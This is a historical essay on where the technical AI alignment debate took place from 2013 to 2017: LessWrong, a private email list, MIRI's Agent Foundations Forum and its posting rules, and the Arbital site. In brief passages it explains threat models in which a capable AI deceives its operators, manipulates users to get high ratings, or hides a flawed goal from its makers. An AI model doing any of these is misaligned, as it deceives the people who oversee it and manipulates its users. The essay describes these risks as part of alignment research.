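# How the technical AI alignment debate scattered across blogs, Arbital and forums, and how the Alignment Forum gathered it

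## The dispute over how to align AI, and where it was argued before 2015

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames it as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". This is hard partly because people can seldom write down what they want in a form that suits machine training. Developers therefore train the system on something they can measure and hope that it continues to match the goal. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and may track long-term benefit fairly well, but a system that maximises it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

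The small group of people who argued about alignment before 2015 were mostly thinking of systems far more capable than any human, where a mistake of this kind might be impossible to correct. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of the rationality community*). Paul Christiano was a younger researcher. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and later ran the language model alignment team at the AI company OpenAI (Filan, 2021). Wei Dai came from cryptography. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists his writing from 1994 onward, including his 1998 proposal for b-money, an electronic currency that the Bitcoin white paper cites, and many posts on LessWrong, the group blog that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

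Between 2015 and 2017, these three and a few others argued across Christiano's blog on Medium, an explanation site named Arbital, a forum that MIRI built, LessWrong comments and private conversation. This scattering may have slowed them down. To judge whether it did, we need some idea of what they disagreed about and how well they had managed earlier, when most of the public argument was on one site.

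### Messy AI or explicit principles

Yudkowsky and Christiano shared many premises. Both thought that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a silly one, and that by default it would gather resources and deceive its operators to achieve that goal. They disagreed about what alignment researchers should work on.

Christiano wanted to align "messy" AI, meaning AI produced by search or training rather than derived from an explicit theory of reasoning. The usual example is a neural network that learns by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numerical settings in small steps to reduce its error on the training examples, without anyone designing the reasoning that results. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wanted to first work out how an ideal reasoner would think, roughly as probability theory describes ideal belief, and then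 design AI from those principles. Others came to call this the MIRI view, although not everyone at MIRI held it.

The argument for principled designs is that people who understand why a system reasons as it does have grounds to expect it to stay aligned, while the makers of a messy system have little evidence beyond its behaviour so far. The argument against is that alignment researchers are a small part of the AI field and are unlikely to out-invent the rest of it, so a method that works only for a kind of AI nobody else is building may come too late to matter. The preference for principled designs did not rest on a belief that messy methods would fail to produce powerful AI. In a MIRI strategy conversation in October 2013, one speaker guessed that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, and that anyone who thought about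 safety from the beginning would build something very different.

Dai thought both men too optimistic. In a 2013 LessWrong post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, he argued that philosophers have rarely settled a hard problem for good, and that nobody can check a philosophical answer the way one checks a proof. ("FAI" stands for "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's older term for an aligned system.) He concluded that a small team that must solve several such problems to build a safe AI cannot become confident that it has solved them. He told Yudkowsky he was afraid that Yudkowsky would solve the problems "incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that he would simply fail to solve them.

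Christiano replied in the comments that researchers might not have to solve these problems. They could aim for machines that pursue what people would have pursued after longer thought, or that leave people in control and able to go on thinking. He said that whether a given machine does this is mostly an empirical question, though a hard one to test. Dai answered that spelling out "thought longer" or "remain in control" was one of the hard problems. Christiano responded that one need not be able to define a thing formally to bring it about. They were still arguing about much of this years later.

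### Christiano's two proposals

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an approval-directed agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano expected such a system's mistakes to be mild. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur becomes a lackadaisical worker, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error from its makers.

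How cautious Arthur is depends on how Hugh rates his actions. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by rating needless caution only slightly below the best action. If stopping at a sound bridge earns, say, 0.995, then stopping has an expected rating just above 0.995 and Arthur stops. Christiano worried more about whether anyone could build a capable agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour reappearing inside it, for instance in the part that predicts what Hugh will say.

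Since Arthur does only what looks good to Hugh, a weak overseer limits a strong agent. Iterated amplification, which Christiano developed more fully later, builds a stronger overseer out of many copies of a weaker assistant. Suppose the task is to name the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. A human expert breaks the question into smaller ones about parts of the document, gives each to a copy of the current assistant, and combines the answers. Training then teaches the assistant to give the whole team's answer on its own. The expert gets copies of the improved assistant, and the cycle repeats. At first the assistant answers at random and the expert does all the work. By the end, if all goes well, the assistant approximates a vast team of copies of the expert.

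Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2018 on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The assistant learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. They acknowledge that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can break up real problems in this way, which the whole proposal depends on.

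### LessWrong, a private email list and conversations in person

Yudkowsky and Dai had both used mailing lists before 2009. After that, LessWrong was the main public venue. Replies appeared beneath each post, so readers could follow an argument on a single page, and Dai's posts on MIRI's strategy typically drew several dozen comments. By 2015, activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

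Christiano had also been writing at length on his own. In 2012 he worked on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means specifying what is good by describing how to identify it. In his version, a human would reflect for a very long time in a benign simulated environment, and the AI would act on the conclusions. In the text on Arbital, Christiano later called that process "truly outlandish" and offered approval direction as a more realistic alternative, because the human overseer need only imagine thinking for a few hours.

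Some of the technical work took place in a closed email group on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. According to *Welcome, new contributors!*, an announcement on the forum that MIRI later built, many of that forum's early users came from this group. MIRI cared about decision theory because an AI may face others who can predict its choices, and the standard theories give poor advice in that situation. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* shows how long ideas stayed on the private list. In April 2010 Gary Drescher, a researcher who had written a book on related questions, posed a problem there about an agent that can simulate its own predictor. Vladimir Slepnev published it on LessWrong thirteen months later, in May 2011. Dai proposed a revision of his own decision theory to the list in 2011, but no public description appeared until September 2013. In November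 2016 he was still pointing out, in a comment on MIRI's forum, that he had suggested something similar in 2011 and that others had made similar proposals too. Someone may well have lost time rediscovering the idea, but this is only a guess.

Other arguments existed only in people's heads. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, described the problem in a thread from about September 2013 under Dai's 2012 post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* He wrote that strategy meetings at MIRI quickly turned to arguments that Yudkowsky and the researcher Carl Shulman had known for five years or more and that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. He had tried many ways of getting them onto paper, including paying people to talk to the two and take notes, mostly without success. Dai found this crazy and said that if the insiders could not write up their ideas,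 everyone else would have to do the work again.

In the same thread Muehlhauser asked Dai to sum up his core disagreements with Yudkowsky and with Christiano. Dai began with how fast AI would arrive, giving even odds to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which one AI improves itself very quickly in one place, and the economist Robin Hanson's, in which the change is slower and spread across many actors. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the fast scenario would probably end in an AI with worthless goals, but he thought the alignment problems were harder than Yudkowsky did. In the slower scenario, Dai expected competition to eliminate most of what people value, which he considered terrible and Hanson considered acceptable. Christiano seemed to Dai about equally uncertain between the two scenarios but much more hopeful about both, and Dai wrote that he was "not entirely sure why yet."

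The summary is useful, and a reader could find it in one place. It is also a little alarming, because Dai had said shortly before that he understood his disagreement with Christiano relatively well, and he had spent part of the previous week arguing directly with Christiano.

### How a dispute ends, and how delay shows

A dispute like this one can end with both sides accepting the same answer, with one side changing its position, or with the two agreeing on exactly where they differ. The last counts as a resolution even though neither side has changed its view, because each then knows what would have to be true for the other to be right. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript of the October 2013 strategy conversation, with a summary of the disagreements the participants had identified, which comes close to this kind of resolution.

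In the comments under *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Christiano considered whether it was worth speeding up AI in order to speed up safety work by more. He had once argued that it would be a big win to speed up serious safety work by 1.1 times as much as AI itself, but Shulman had talked him into a higher threshold in what he called "a very short discussion". By August 2013 Christiano tentatively favoured the trade at a ratio of two and thought it clearly good at ten, and he took Dai to reject it at any ratio. Dai's reply addressed a different point, where he thought Christiano had misread him, so the two had not agreed that this was where they differed.

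Delay is harder to see than resolution. In a written record, it shows up as long gaps before replies, unanswered objections, points that people have to repeat, and ignorance of what the other side currently thinks. None of these proves delay, because a long gap may mean only that someone was busy, and someone may have answered an objection in conversation.

Debate on LessWrong in 2013 already suffered from unanswered criticism, slow replies, repetition, and answers put off to a later conversation. Dai complained that people at MIRI often did not respond to his criticisms. Muehlhauser said that replies took enormous amounts of time and asked which posts Dai most wanted answered. Muehlhauser replied to Dai's 2012 post more than fifteen months after Dai published it. Christiano remarked midway through an exchange with Dai that he thought he was repeating himself. Dai was busy that day and put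 off part of his answer until "later or when we meet". Another reader then asked whether the two had talked at a recent workshop and would share the outcome.

Most of this had causes unrelated to the number of websites. Muehlhauser was short of time. Dai found it hard to argue with several people at once, because he had to "swap in" a different set of assumptions for each. He also thought Yudkowsky much the better debater in real time and preferred to argue in writing, so meeting in person would not obviously have solved the problem of slow replies. The split between sites did cause one lapse, though. Dai accused MIRI of making almost no effort to interest people in strategy, and Muehlhauser pointed to the analyses he had been publishing on MIRI's blog. Dai conceded that he followed LessWrong more closely and had overlooked them. He asked why Muehlhauser did not post such analyses in both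 places, and noted that the one piece Muehlhauser had crossposted had drawn eleven comments on LessWrong and none on MIRI's blog.

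## The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and who could post on it, 2015

In March 2015 MIRI launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (the Agent Foundations Forum for short), a site for technical research on alignment, in addition to its own blog and LessWrong. Anyone could read the forum, but only members could post freely. The Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018.

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum launched on 18 March 2015, the date of MIRI's blog announcement, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), which opens with the word "today". Patrick LaVictoire, who joined MIRI's research staff that month, also told LessWrong readers in *New forum for MIRI research* that the launch was "today", but the archive on GreaterWrong (2015), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates his post to the afternoon of 19 March, California time. An EA Forum entry by Pablo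 (2022) dates LaVictoire's welcome post on the new forum to 23 March, but MIRI quoted that post on 18 March, so he must have written it by then. He rewrote part of it after complaints from LessWrong readers, which may explain the later date.

### Why MIRI wanted a separate site

The forum had existed for several months before its launch. Anyone could read it, but only a handful of people wrote on it. MIRI meant it to replace the closed email list on decision theory, and veterans of that list were the forum's first members. Vladimir Slepnev first pushed for the forum, and Benya Fallenstein wrote the software with Elliott Jin and Alice Monday.

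In *Welcome!*, her post to these first users, Fallenstein wrote that LessWrong had hosted some discussion of technical alignment work, but that the subject had never been entirely on topic there. MIRI also had a backlog of results that were easy enough to write up, but needed so much motivation and context that a stand-alone report was a large job. Write-ups for readers who already knew the background could be much shorter. One idea she planned to post within two weeks was for an AI that predicts events in the world but has no incentive to manipulate people into being easier to predict. She wrote that the idea had some known problems and probably some undiscovered ones.

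Embarrassment was also a reason for creating a narrower site. A comment under LaVictoire's announcement explained that when MIRI sent academic researchers to LessWrong, they wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter (the subject of a long novel Yudkowsky had just finished writing) on the same site as decision theory.

In July 2015, MIRI's *An Astounding Year* described the forum as a place to publish and discuss partial results with "the broader community working on these problems". That community was fairly small. MIRI's *2014 in review*, which came out around the time of the launch, reported that MIRI had four full-time technical researchers and that about 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop. On launch day, MIRI highlighted eight forum posts by six people: Fallenstein, who wrote three of them, Slepnev, LaVictoire, Nate Soares, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen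 and Paul Christiano. Christiano was therefore involved from the beginning, despite his disagreements with MIRI.

### How an outsider could contribute

A few days before the launch, the organisers showed the members a draft of the rules. The administrators invited members, who could write posts and comments and "Like" other people's. Anyone else who wanted to contribute had to log in with a Facebook account. The organisers chose Facebook because it kept out some of the spam, and they hoped to add other ways to register when they had time to program them.

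Under the draft, a non-member with this login could only submit a title and a link to something on another site, such as a post on Medium or a personal blog. At first only members and the submitter could see the link, but it became visible to everyone if enough members Liked it. A non-member who linked to good original work of their own could expect full membership.

According to a follow-up comment, one Like from a member would allow members to reply to a contribution, and two would make it public. The comment applied this rule to non-members' comments as well as their links, whereas the draft had covered only links. Because the comment came later and described how the system would work at the start, non-members could probably comment from opening day. Neither version let a non-member write a full post on the forum.

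Suppose a graduate student with no connection to MIRI reads Fallenstein's post on predictors in the spring of 2015 and finds a problem nobody had found yet. She logs in through Facebook. If her objection is short, she submits it as a comment. If it takes three pages and some equations, she has to publish it on a blog and submit the link. Either way, the public can't see her submission yet. Fallenstein finds it useful and Likes it, which lets her reply at once, but the objection and the reply stay hidden from the public until a second member Likes the objection, perhaps a week later.

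If the student then wants to reply to Fallenstein, her reply is also a non-member's contribution and needs two more Likes. An exchange in which she posts twice needs four Likes before the public can read all of it, while the same exchange between two members needs none. The administrators could remove this requirement by making her a member, a status that under the draft rules she could earn by linking to good work of her own.

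The rules made it awkward to answer an objection that members thought was wrong. Nobody could reply to a contribution until a member had Liked it, so a member who wanted to explain the mistake in public first had to endorse the objection, and then find a second member to do the same. If no member Liked it, the student would get no reply and could not tell whether the members had rejected her objection or never read it. How often this happened is unknown.

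### Newcomers' work on other sites

These rules scattered the debate further. A newcomer had to publish anything long elsewhere first, and readers could comment on it there as well as on the forum.

Discussion of a post by Vanessa Kosoy was also split between two sites in the week of the launch. On 17 March she published "Identity and quining in UDT" on LessWrong under the username Squark. The post was about the decision theory that Wei Dai had proposed. Two days later she linked to it on the new forum. GreaterWrong, which now archives posts from both sites, shows 27 comments under the original and 5 under the link.

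The rule may not have forced Kosoy to do this, because she may already have been a member. Members also linked to work elsewhere. LaVictoire, who certainly had full rights, linked on 22 March to a document on Overleaf, a site for writing mathematical papers. Christiano could post anything on the forum but kept his Medium blog. So the access rules explain why newcomers' longer work was on other sites, but they explain little about where established researchers chose to write.

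### The case for restricting who could post

The organisers wanted a forum where anyone could read a high-quality conversation, but new people could join it only through a careful procedure. They thought any useful place on the internet needs serious moderation, and they took their standard from Hacker News, where programmers share links, and MathOverflow, where research mathematicians answer each other's questions. MathOverflow gives users more privileges as they earn the trust of others. Two of its founders, David Zureick-Brown and Anton Geraschenko, advised on the forum's design.

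The case for limiting who could post is more persuasive for this forum than for an ordinary discussion site because of the nature of the work. One of the forum's main topics was logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or disproved. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) describes two requirements for a good method. If a reasoner knows that a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, its probabilities for those outputs should add up to at most 1, even if it cannot run the computation. And after seeing enough digits of π, it should guess that 3 and 8 turn up equally often in the long run, although nobody has proved this. During 2015 MIRI's researchers found one algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible. A reader needs a good deal of preparation to help with a problem like that, and confident but confused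 contributions take up the time of the few people who could be working on it.

The forum was also much more open than what it replaced. Anyone could have read a problem like Gary Drescher's on the day a member posted it, instead of thirteen months later. According to *Welcome, new contributors!*, one aim was to let new people find the forum and join it directly, which they couldn't do with an email list they had never heard of.

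MathOverflow is an imperfect precedent. Newcomers there can post questions and answers straight away and earn lesser rights, such as voting, later, whereas the Agent Foundations Forum restricted posting itself. Judging whether a research programme makes sense also differs from judging whether a proof is correct, because mathematicians who dislike a proof can usually still agree on whether it works. The people giving Likes in 2015 mostly came from one mailing list and shared the background assumptions that Fallenstein was counting on. A newcomer who extended their work had a fair chance of two Likes, but one who thought the assumptions were mistaken needed approval from the people least likely to agree. The organisers did not really address this problem in their case for quality.

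### What members could discuss

The topic rules drew the loudest complaints in 2015. The forum welcomed work on logical uncertainty, decision theory, corrigibility (designing an AI that will let its makers correct it) and value learning (having an AI work out what people value). LaVictoire's first version of the welcome post ruled out "recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning", along with anything nobody could yet usefully formalise or model mathematically.

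Readers objected to both in the LessWrong thread *New forum for MIRI research*. One pointed out that banning ideas that were not yet mathematical would exclude the work of making them mathematical, and might encourage people to dress up vague ideas in symbols. Another worried that the wording would put off AI researchers sympathetic to safety. LaVictoire agreed that he wanted to allow half-formalised ideas and asked for better wording. The revised list excluded "non-technical philosophizing" and "general advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning", unless they bore directly on a relevant topic. It also excluded existential risk, effective altruism, human rationality and general futurism.

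One reader called the forum an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and said they would not take part. Someone replied that the forum had to concentrate on groundwork for systems smarter than people, and that there were plenty of other places to discuss the latest techniques. The reader answered that safety research would not develop separately from AI research, and that "there really isn't a place to discuss practical safety and artificial intelligence".

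A researcher who was working for MIRI while taking a master's degree in AI then described the forum's scope more broadly. The researcher said a post giving reasons why deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) can or cannot learn human values would "definitely" be on topic, but a report on how well it performs on standard tasks would not. The objector brought up recommendation systems that show whisky advertisements to alcoholics, and suggested that building even a simple one that respected its creators' values would be real progress. The researcher thought a small demonstration of value learning along those lines would also be on topic.

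By this account, the rule was much less strict than it looked. It excluded news about machine learning but allowed arguments about whether machine learning could be made safe. Someone who read only the list could easily have missed this, and the clarification was in a comment thread on a different site.

The underlying dispute was whether proofs about idealised designs would apply to messy AI. The MIRI researcher argued that one should first solve the problem for a computer with unlimited power, because that is easier, and then ask how far practical methods such as deep learning can stand in for the ideal parts of the design. The researcher's precedent was Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation before anyone had a general-purpose computer. The objector replied that Charles Babbage had designed such a machine for practical purposes a century earlier, and that theory usually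 advances alongside working technology. The objector also thought the first very capable AI would probably be a "hodge-podge" of techniques, so a proof about an idealised reasoner might not apply to it. The researcher answered that programmers often rely on what a component does without knowing how it does it, so a proof could still apply to a hodge-podge if its parts met certain standards.

The two did agree that practical considerations should inform a good deal of safety research. The researcher said they still differed over solutions that assume unlimited computing power, which the objector thought almost entirely useless and the researcher thought quite useful. This exchange, which came close to identifying exactly where the two sides differed, took place on LessWrong, where neither of them needed a Like to take part. LaVictoire's announcement there drew 43 comments, while his welcome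 post on the forum drew 2.

### Who used the forum in 2015

MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts on the forum in 2015, by MIRI's count. Soares, who became MIRI's executive director that year, used the number of posts as one measure of the organisation's success. Researchers also shared unfinished work early on the forum, as Fallenstein had hoped. Kosoy had not formally published her large body of results on logical uncertainty, but outsiders could read much of it there. In the days after the launch, Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor, who joined MIRI's staff in August, each wrote a digest of earlier work on one topic. These digests must have helped newcomers more than the bare list of posts did.

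MIRI's figure covers its own circle. It doesn't include the number of members, the number of links from outsiders, or how many of those links reached two Likes, so we can't calculate how much the rules kept out. A low number would be hard to interpret anyway, since few people could do this kind of work. Slow replies would also be ambiguous. Under Fallenstein's welcome post, one of the first users warned that very mathematical discussions move more slowly than those on most forums because proposals take longer to write and digest, and urged people not to be discouraged if nobody seemed to be responding.

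Two people may have joined by the route set out in the rules. Kosoy posted her link on 19 March, and Kaj Sotala, who researched how an AI might learn human values, posted one on 22 March to a paper on another site. By December Kosoy was publishing long technical posts on the forum itself, according to GreaterWrong, and MIRI lists both among its paid research associates for the year. But MIRI could have invited either of them without a link, and neither is known to have started as a non-member.

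The closest thing to an account from someone kept out comes from the LessWrong reader who refused to take part, but that reader objected to the topic rules. When the LessWrong team announced the forum's replacement in 2018, Raymond Arnold acknowledged in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that aspects of the old site's design had made it "harder to onboard new researchers", and wrote that it now seemed valuable to widen its scope. He did not say which aspects, and he still thought that alignment researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum".

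## Arbital's attempt to host explanation and debate, 2015 to 2017

In 2015, while MIRI was admitting its first members to the Agent Foundations Forum, Yudkowsky and the programmer Alexei Andreev were building Arbital, a much more ambitious website. They wanted it to explain difficult subjects to anyone and to keep each argument in one place, and they chose alignment as its first topic. They never found enough writers for either purpose, and Andreev had given up by the end of 2017.

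Much of this history comes from Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018). He wrote it from memory, at least a year after most of the events, and warned that some dates might be off. Yudkowsky and the two other members of the team reviewed it before he published it.

### One place for each argument

Yudkowsky pitched the idea for Arbital to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into similar earlier projects, found that nearly all of them were defunct, and said no. He changed his mind in January 2015, after failing to find a better startup idea. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote all the code.

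Andreev didn't understand the whole plan until about the summer. It consisted of five problems to solve in rough order. The first was explanation. Each page would explain one concept, and the site would arrange pages into a sequence that suited what a particular reader already knew. The second was debate in blog posts and comments, which the founders wanted to be high-quality and centralised. The third was notifying users about replies, new articles and proposed edits. The fourth was rating pages and comments by quality without letting anyone game the result. The fifth was karma, which meant deciding how to rate users, what a rating should allow them to do, and whether a reputation in mathematics should count in art.

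The founders used "centralised" to mean that each argument would happen only once, in one place. In *Arbital: fixing online discussion* (2016), Andreev imagined people arguing once about whether vitamin D3 is a better supplement than vitamin D2, after which anyone who raised the question would find the answer and the reasoning. Yudkowsky made the same point in *Arbital: Solving online explanations*, written in early 2016. Wikipedia had ended arguments about the population of Melbourne, and he wanted Arbital to do the same for disputed questions, with every branch of an argument in one place and some sign of who believed what. Such a record would have helped Luke Muehlhauser in 2013, when he was trying to write down MIRI's old strategy arguments, though someone would still have had to compile it. Of the planned debate features, only a basic comment system existed in January 2016.

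### Requisites and claims

Arbital used requisites to order its pages, as Andreev described in *Arbital features* (2015). For each page, authors listed the concepts they assumed readers already knew. Readers could mark at the bottom of any page that they understood it, and the site kept this record when they opened another.

Suppose a reader wants to learn about integrals, and Arbital's page on integrals lists derivatives as a requisite. If she has already marked derivatives as understood, she can start at once. If she hasn't, Arbital can send her first to any pages that the derivatives page requires, and then to derivatives. She can also switch to a "lens", an alternative version of a page for people with a different background. One lens on derivatives might use pictures of tangents where the main page uses limits and formal notation.

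Requisites looked like a good fit for MIRI's results, which Fallenstein had found slow to write up because of the background they needed. An author could write the short version and leave the background to other pages. But someone had to write those pages too, and Andreev found it very hard to write pages that worked in any order and also formed a coherent sequence. The team spent months adjusting the system so that it worked on about 30 pages. Andreev later thought they should have left the system alone and looked for users.

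Claims became prominent later, when the team turned to debate. A claim was a page with a single proposition on which readers voted. They would give a probability for "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer", or mark how far they agreed with a proposal that countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin. Other readers could see how each person had voted. Bloggers could use the same claim in several posts, so discussion of it would build up in one place even if the posts were scattered.

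A device like this might help people find exactly where they differ. If one researcher gives a proposition 90% and another gives it 10%, they have located a disagreement without writing anything, but they may have read the proposition differently. One Arbital user posted the claim that unambiguous claims are significantly more useful, and tried to set an example by defining "significantly" as at least 30% more valuable to people sharing models. Another user replied that the 30% didn't make much sense, and the first admitted that removing the ambiguity had been harder than expected.

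Almost from the start, the team had ruled out the more obvious design, a tree of arguments, rebuttals and counter-rebuttals. In *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), a status report for LessWrong readers, Andreev said that such trees are hard to read and take a lot of work to maintain. He called the claims feature "moderately successful". The team also considered supporting double crux, a technique where two people look for a statement that both their positions depend on, but never got to it.

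### From alignment to mathematics, and from mathematics to debate

Andreev launched a private beta for MIRI at the end of 2015. The team's announcement, *Now I am become Life, the protector of worlds* (2015), described it as an alpha version with about 20% of the planned features. The first users were mostly safety researchers from MIRI and from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The team's first priority was making Arbital "the place to discuss AI safety research", and it asked users to move existing material there. Andreev was excited that people other than Yudkowsky would finally use the site, but it took many months before anyone else at MIRI did, and they started slowly.

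The wider public first heard of Arbital in the spring of 2016, when Yudkowsky released an interactive guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. In survey results the team published in *Some men just want to watch the world learn*, 77% of respondents wanted to learn other topics the same way, although only 62% said they had understood Arbital's core features by the end. Andreev could not tell whether readers liked the format or Yudkowsky's writing.

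Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April, and the team moved its main effort from alignment to mathematics because it believed a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never win general respect. At the height of this phase, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages each week, and 50 to 200 people read the site each day, most of them arriving through a redirect from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. In August the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time, Andreev, Rogstad and Zolayvar concluded that things were going badly and took over product decisions from Yudkowsky.

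After about a month of deliberation, the team dropped explanations and turned to debate. In December 2016, Andreev and Eric Bruylant, who looked after the site's community, offered Arbital as a replacement for LessWrong in *Arbital as single conversational locus* (2016). They were responding to Anna Salamon, one of their advisers, who had just posted a plea on LessWrong for a single place of discussion. Their best guess was that LessWrong would at some point become an archive and Arbital its official successor. But the team wrote in another announcement of the move to debate that replacing LessWrong was "not an explicit goal".

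The new phase lasted only a few months. Andreev burned out at the beginning of 2017 and took a month off. He came back convinced that the plan would not work. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue, and they left, which ended the first version of Arbital. Andreev spent the rest of the year on a second version, a blogging network for mathematicians, until he found he could no longer work on that either.

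Arbital's developers worked mainly on alignment for only a few months after the beta opened, then built for mathematicians and later for LessWrong's general readership. At one point Arbital advised writers that it was "probably best to blog elsewhere for now". Yudkowsky kept writing alignment pages there in 2017, and an index of the site also lists essays by Christiano, so alignment researchers had one more site to check.

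In 2018 Andreev concluded that, ironically, AI safety had since become respectable enough to support a site by itself. He said that if he worked in this area again, he would go back to building an explanation site for Yudkowsky and others who wanted to write about AI safety.

### Why so few people wrote on it

Readers of the 2017 status report blamed Arbital's limits on who could contribute. One asked whether Andreev had really run an unpromoted, invite-only platform and then decided that it failed because too few people contributed. Andreev denied that it was invite-only, but the two were partly talking about different things. In early 2016 only selected invitees could comment or edit, because the team had not yet built the tools to manage many contributors. By December anyone could create pages and claims, but the team admitted people to its main community, Arbital Labs, a few at a time,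 and did not promise to show outsiders' work in the feed there. Outsiders could vote on claims and propose comments, though by default the page's owner had to approve each comment. Andreev called this precaution against trolls somewhat premature.

An outsider who wanted to object to an argument on Arbital was therefore in much the same position as a non-member on the Agent Foundations Forum. On Arbital, however, approval could depend on one person instead of two members, and that person might well be the author of the argument she was criticising.

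The complaint about promotion is also fair, at least for alignment. A commenter on the postmortem said they had searched LessWrong for links to Arbital and found none outside its wiki. Another reader had linked to one of Yudkowsky's pages, but had found them only by accident, after somebody mentioned them on the Agent Foundations Forum. A third thought Yudkowsky could easily have had ten or a hundred times as many readers by sharing the best essays on Facebook once a month, and supposed he was deliberately waiting until the product was ready. Yudkowsky said in the same thread that he had never expected the versions the team actually built to attract many users.

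Arbital had too few writers during its mathematics phase, even though the team approached forums and many individuals and Yudkowsky promoted that version on Facebook. Restricted access therefore explains less about this phase.

Andreev partly blamed the design. The site had a question-and-answer system where nobody asked questions, and private subdomains for groups. Greg Schwartz, a designer who worked on the screens in 2015, kept urging him to drop features. Andreev later thought Schwartz had been wrong about some specifics but right about the underlying problem. For a long time the team had no short explanation of what Arbital was, which made it hard to interest anyone in it.

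The complexity came partly from relying on Yudkowsky as the sole designer. He was also the only person who used the site seriously, so the team built features around his needs, with little testing from anyone else. He often overruled the others. Andreev thought he always had a decent reason, but the others could not predict what he would want next and had to wait for him. Andreev used to joke that they would end up with a website only one person in the world could use. Work slowed after three others took over from Yudkowsky, because they debated every detail together.

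By Yudkowsky's account, the team never built what he designed. He said that he had planned incentives for writers from the start, and that the project ran out of time before anyone implemented them. This is hard to refute because nobody tested the full design, but for the same reason he has no evidence from users to support his confidence in it.

Andreev came to think that people were the main obstacle. Almost everyone he spoke to wanted better online debate, but almost nobody would work for it. They pictured someone else writing the content while they read some of it and perhaps left a comment or two. He included himself in this. A commenter objected that the team had approached only a few people about debate, which is weak evidence for a claim about nearly everyone. Andreev answered that those few were keen on the platform and already spent a lot of time blogging, so less keen people would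 presumably have done even less.

A mathematician whom the team had invited to write in 2016 gave a more specific reason for not doing so. He found writing on Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, almost too easy, because someone asked a definite question and then thanked him. On Arbital, he would have had to choose a topic, fit it into a sequence that other people had written, and address a reader he could not picture. A founder of the Czech Wikipedia community added that Wikipedia depends on a dedicated group of editors who earn standing and influence by working together, and he or she saw little sign that Arbital had planned for this. If they are right, people's willingness to contribute depends a good deal on what a site gives them in return. Andreev conceded something similar when he called the lively new version of LessWrong, which opened in 2017, some evidence against his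 view. He still thought that most people would not do the harder work of building detailed models out of explicit claims, especially with others and without their names attached.

His own list of mistakes includes not pushing to move the Agent Foundations Forum onto Arbital at the end of 2015, once the site basically worked. He held back because the plan put explanations before discussion, and the forum was for discussion. In hindsight he thought he should have taken whatever users he could get, and the forum's were easy to reach. The move would have put MIRI's technical exchanges on the same site as Yudkowsky's explanations of the problems behind them. The forum's members might not have agreed to it, though, given how slowly MIRI's staff took up Arbital when they were its only users.

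### What became of the alignment pages

When Andreev closed the company, he arranged for the software and other intellectual property to go to MIRI. The site stayed online but decayed. In 2019 the LessWrong user emmab published a copy in *Arbital Scrape V2* because the original had become "unusably slow". Patrick Stevens, who had written many of the mathematics pages, replied that he had asked for a copy of the data about a year before and been told it was too difficult. GreaterWrong also put up a mirror. In its last years the original site no longer let anyone register or log in, so even authors could not correct their own pages.

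In February 2025 the LessWrong team, working with MIRI, moved Arbital's public pages into LessWrong's wiki. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words, mostly on alignment-related subjects. The team planned to redirect the old links once he approved. It kept the requisites and reading paths on the imported pages but gave writers no way to use them on new ones. Lenses now appear as tabs, and the team also brought back claims, which were nearly identical to a prediction feature LessWrong once had.

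At the same time, the team published *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* (2025), a reading list of 38 entries. In the introduction they say that most of the material has had fewer readers than its quality deserves, "perhaps because the platform didn't take off". For some people arguing about alignment in 2016 and 2017, the fullest statement of Yudkowsky's position may therefore have been on a site they did not read.

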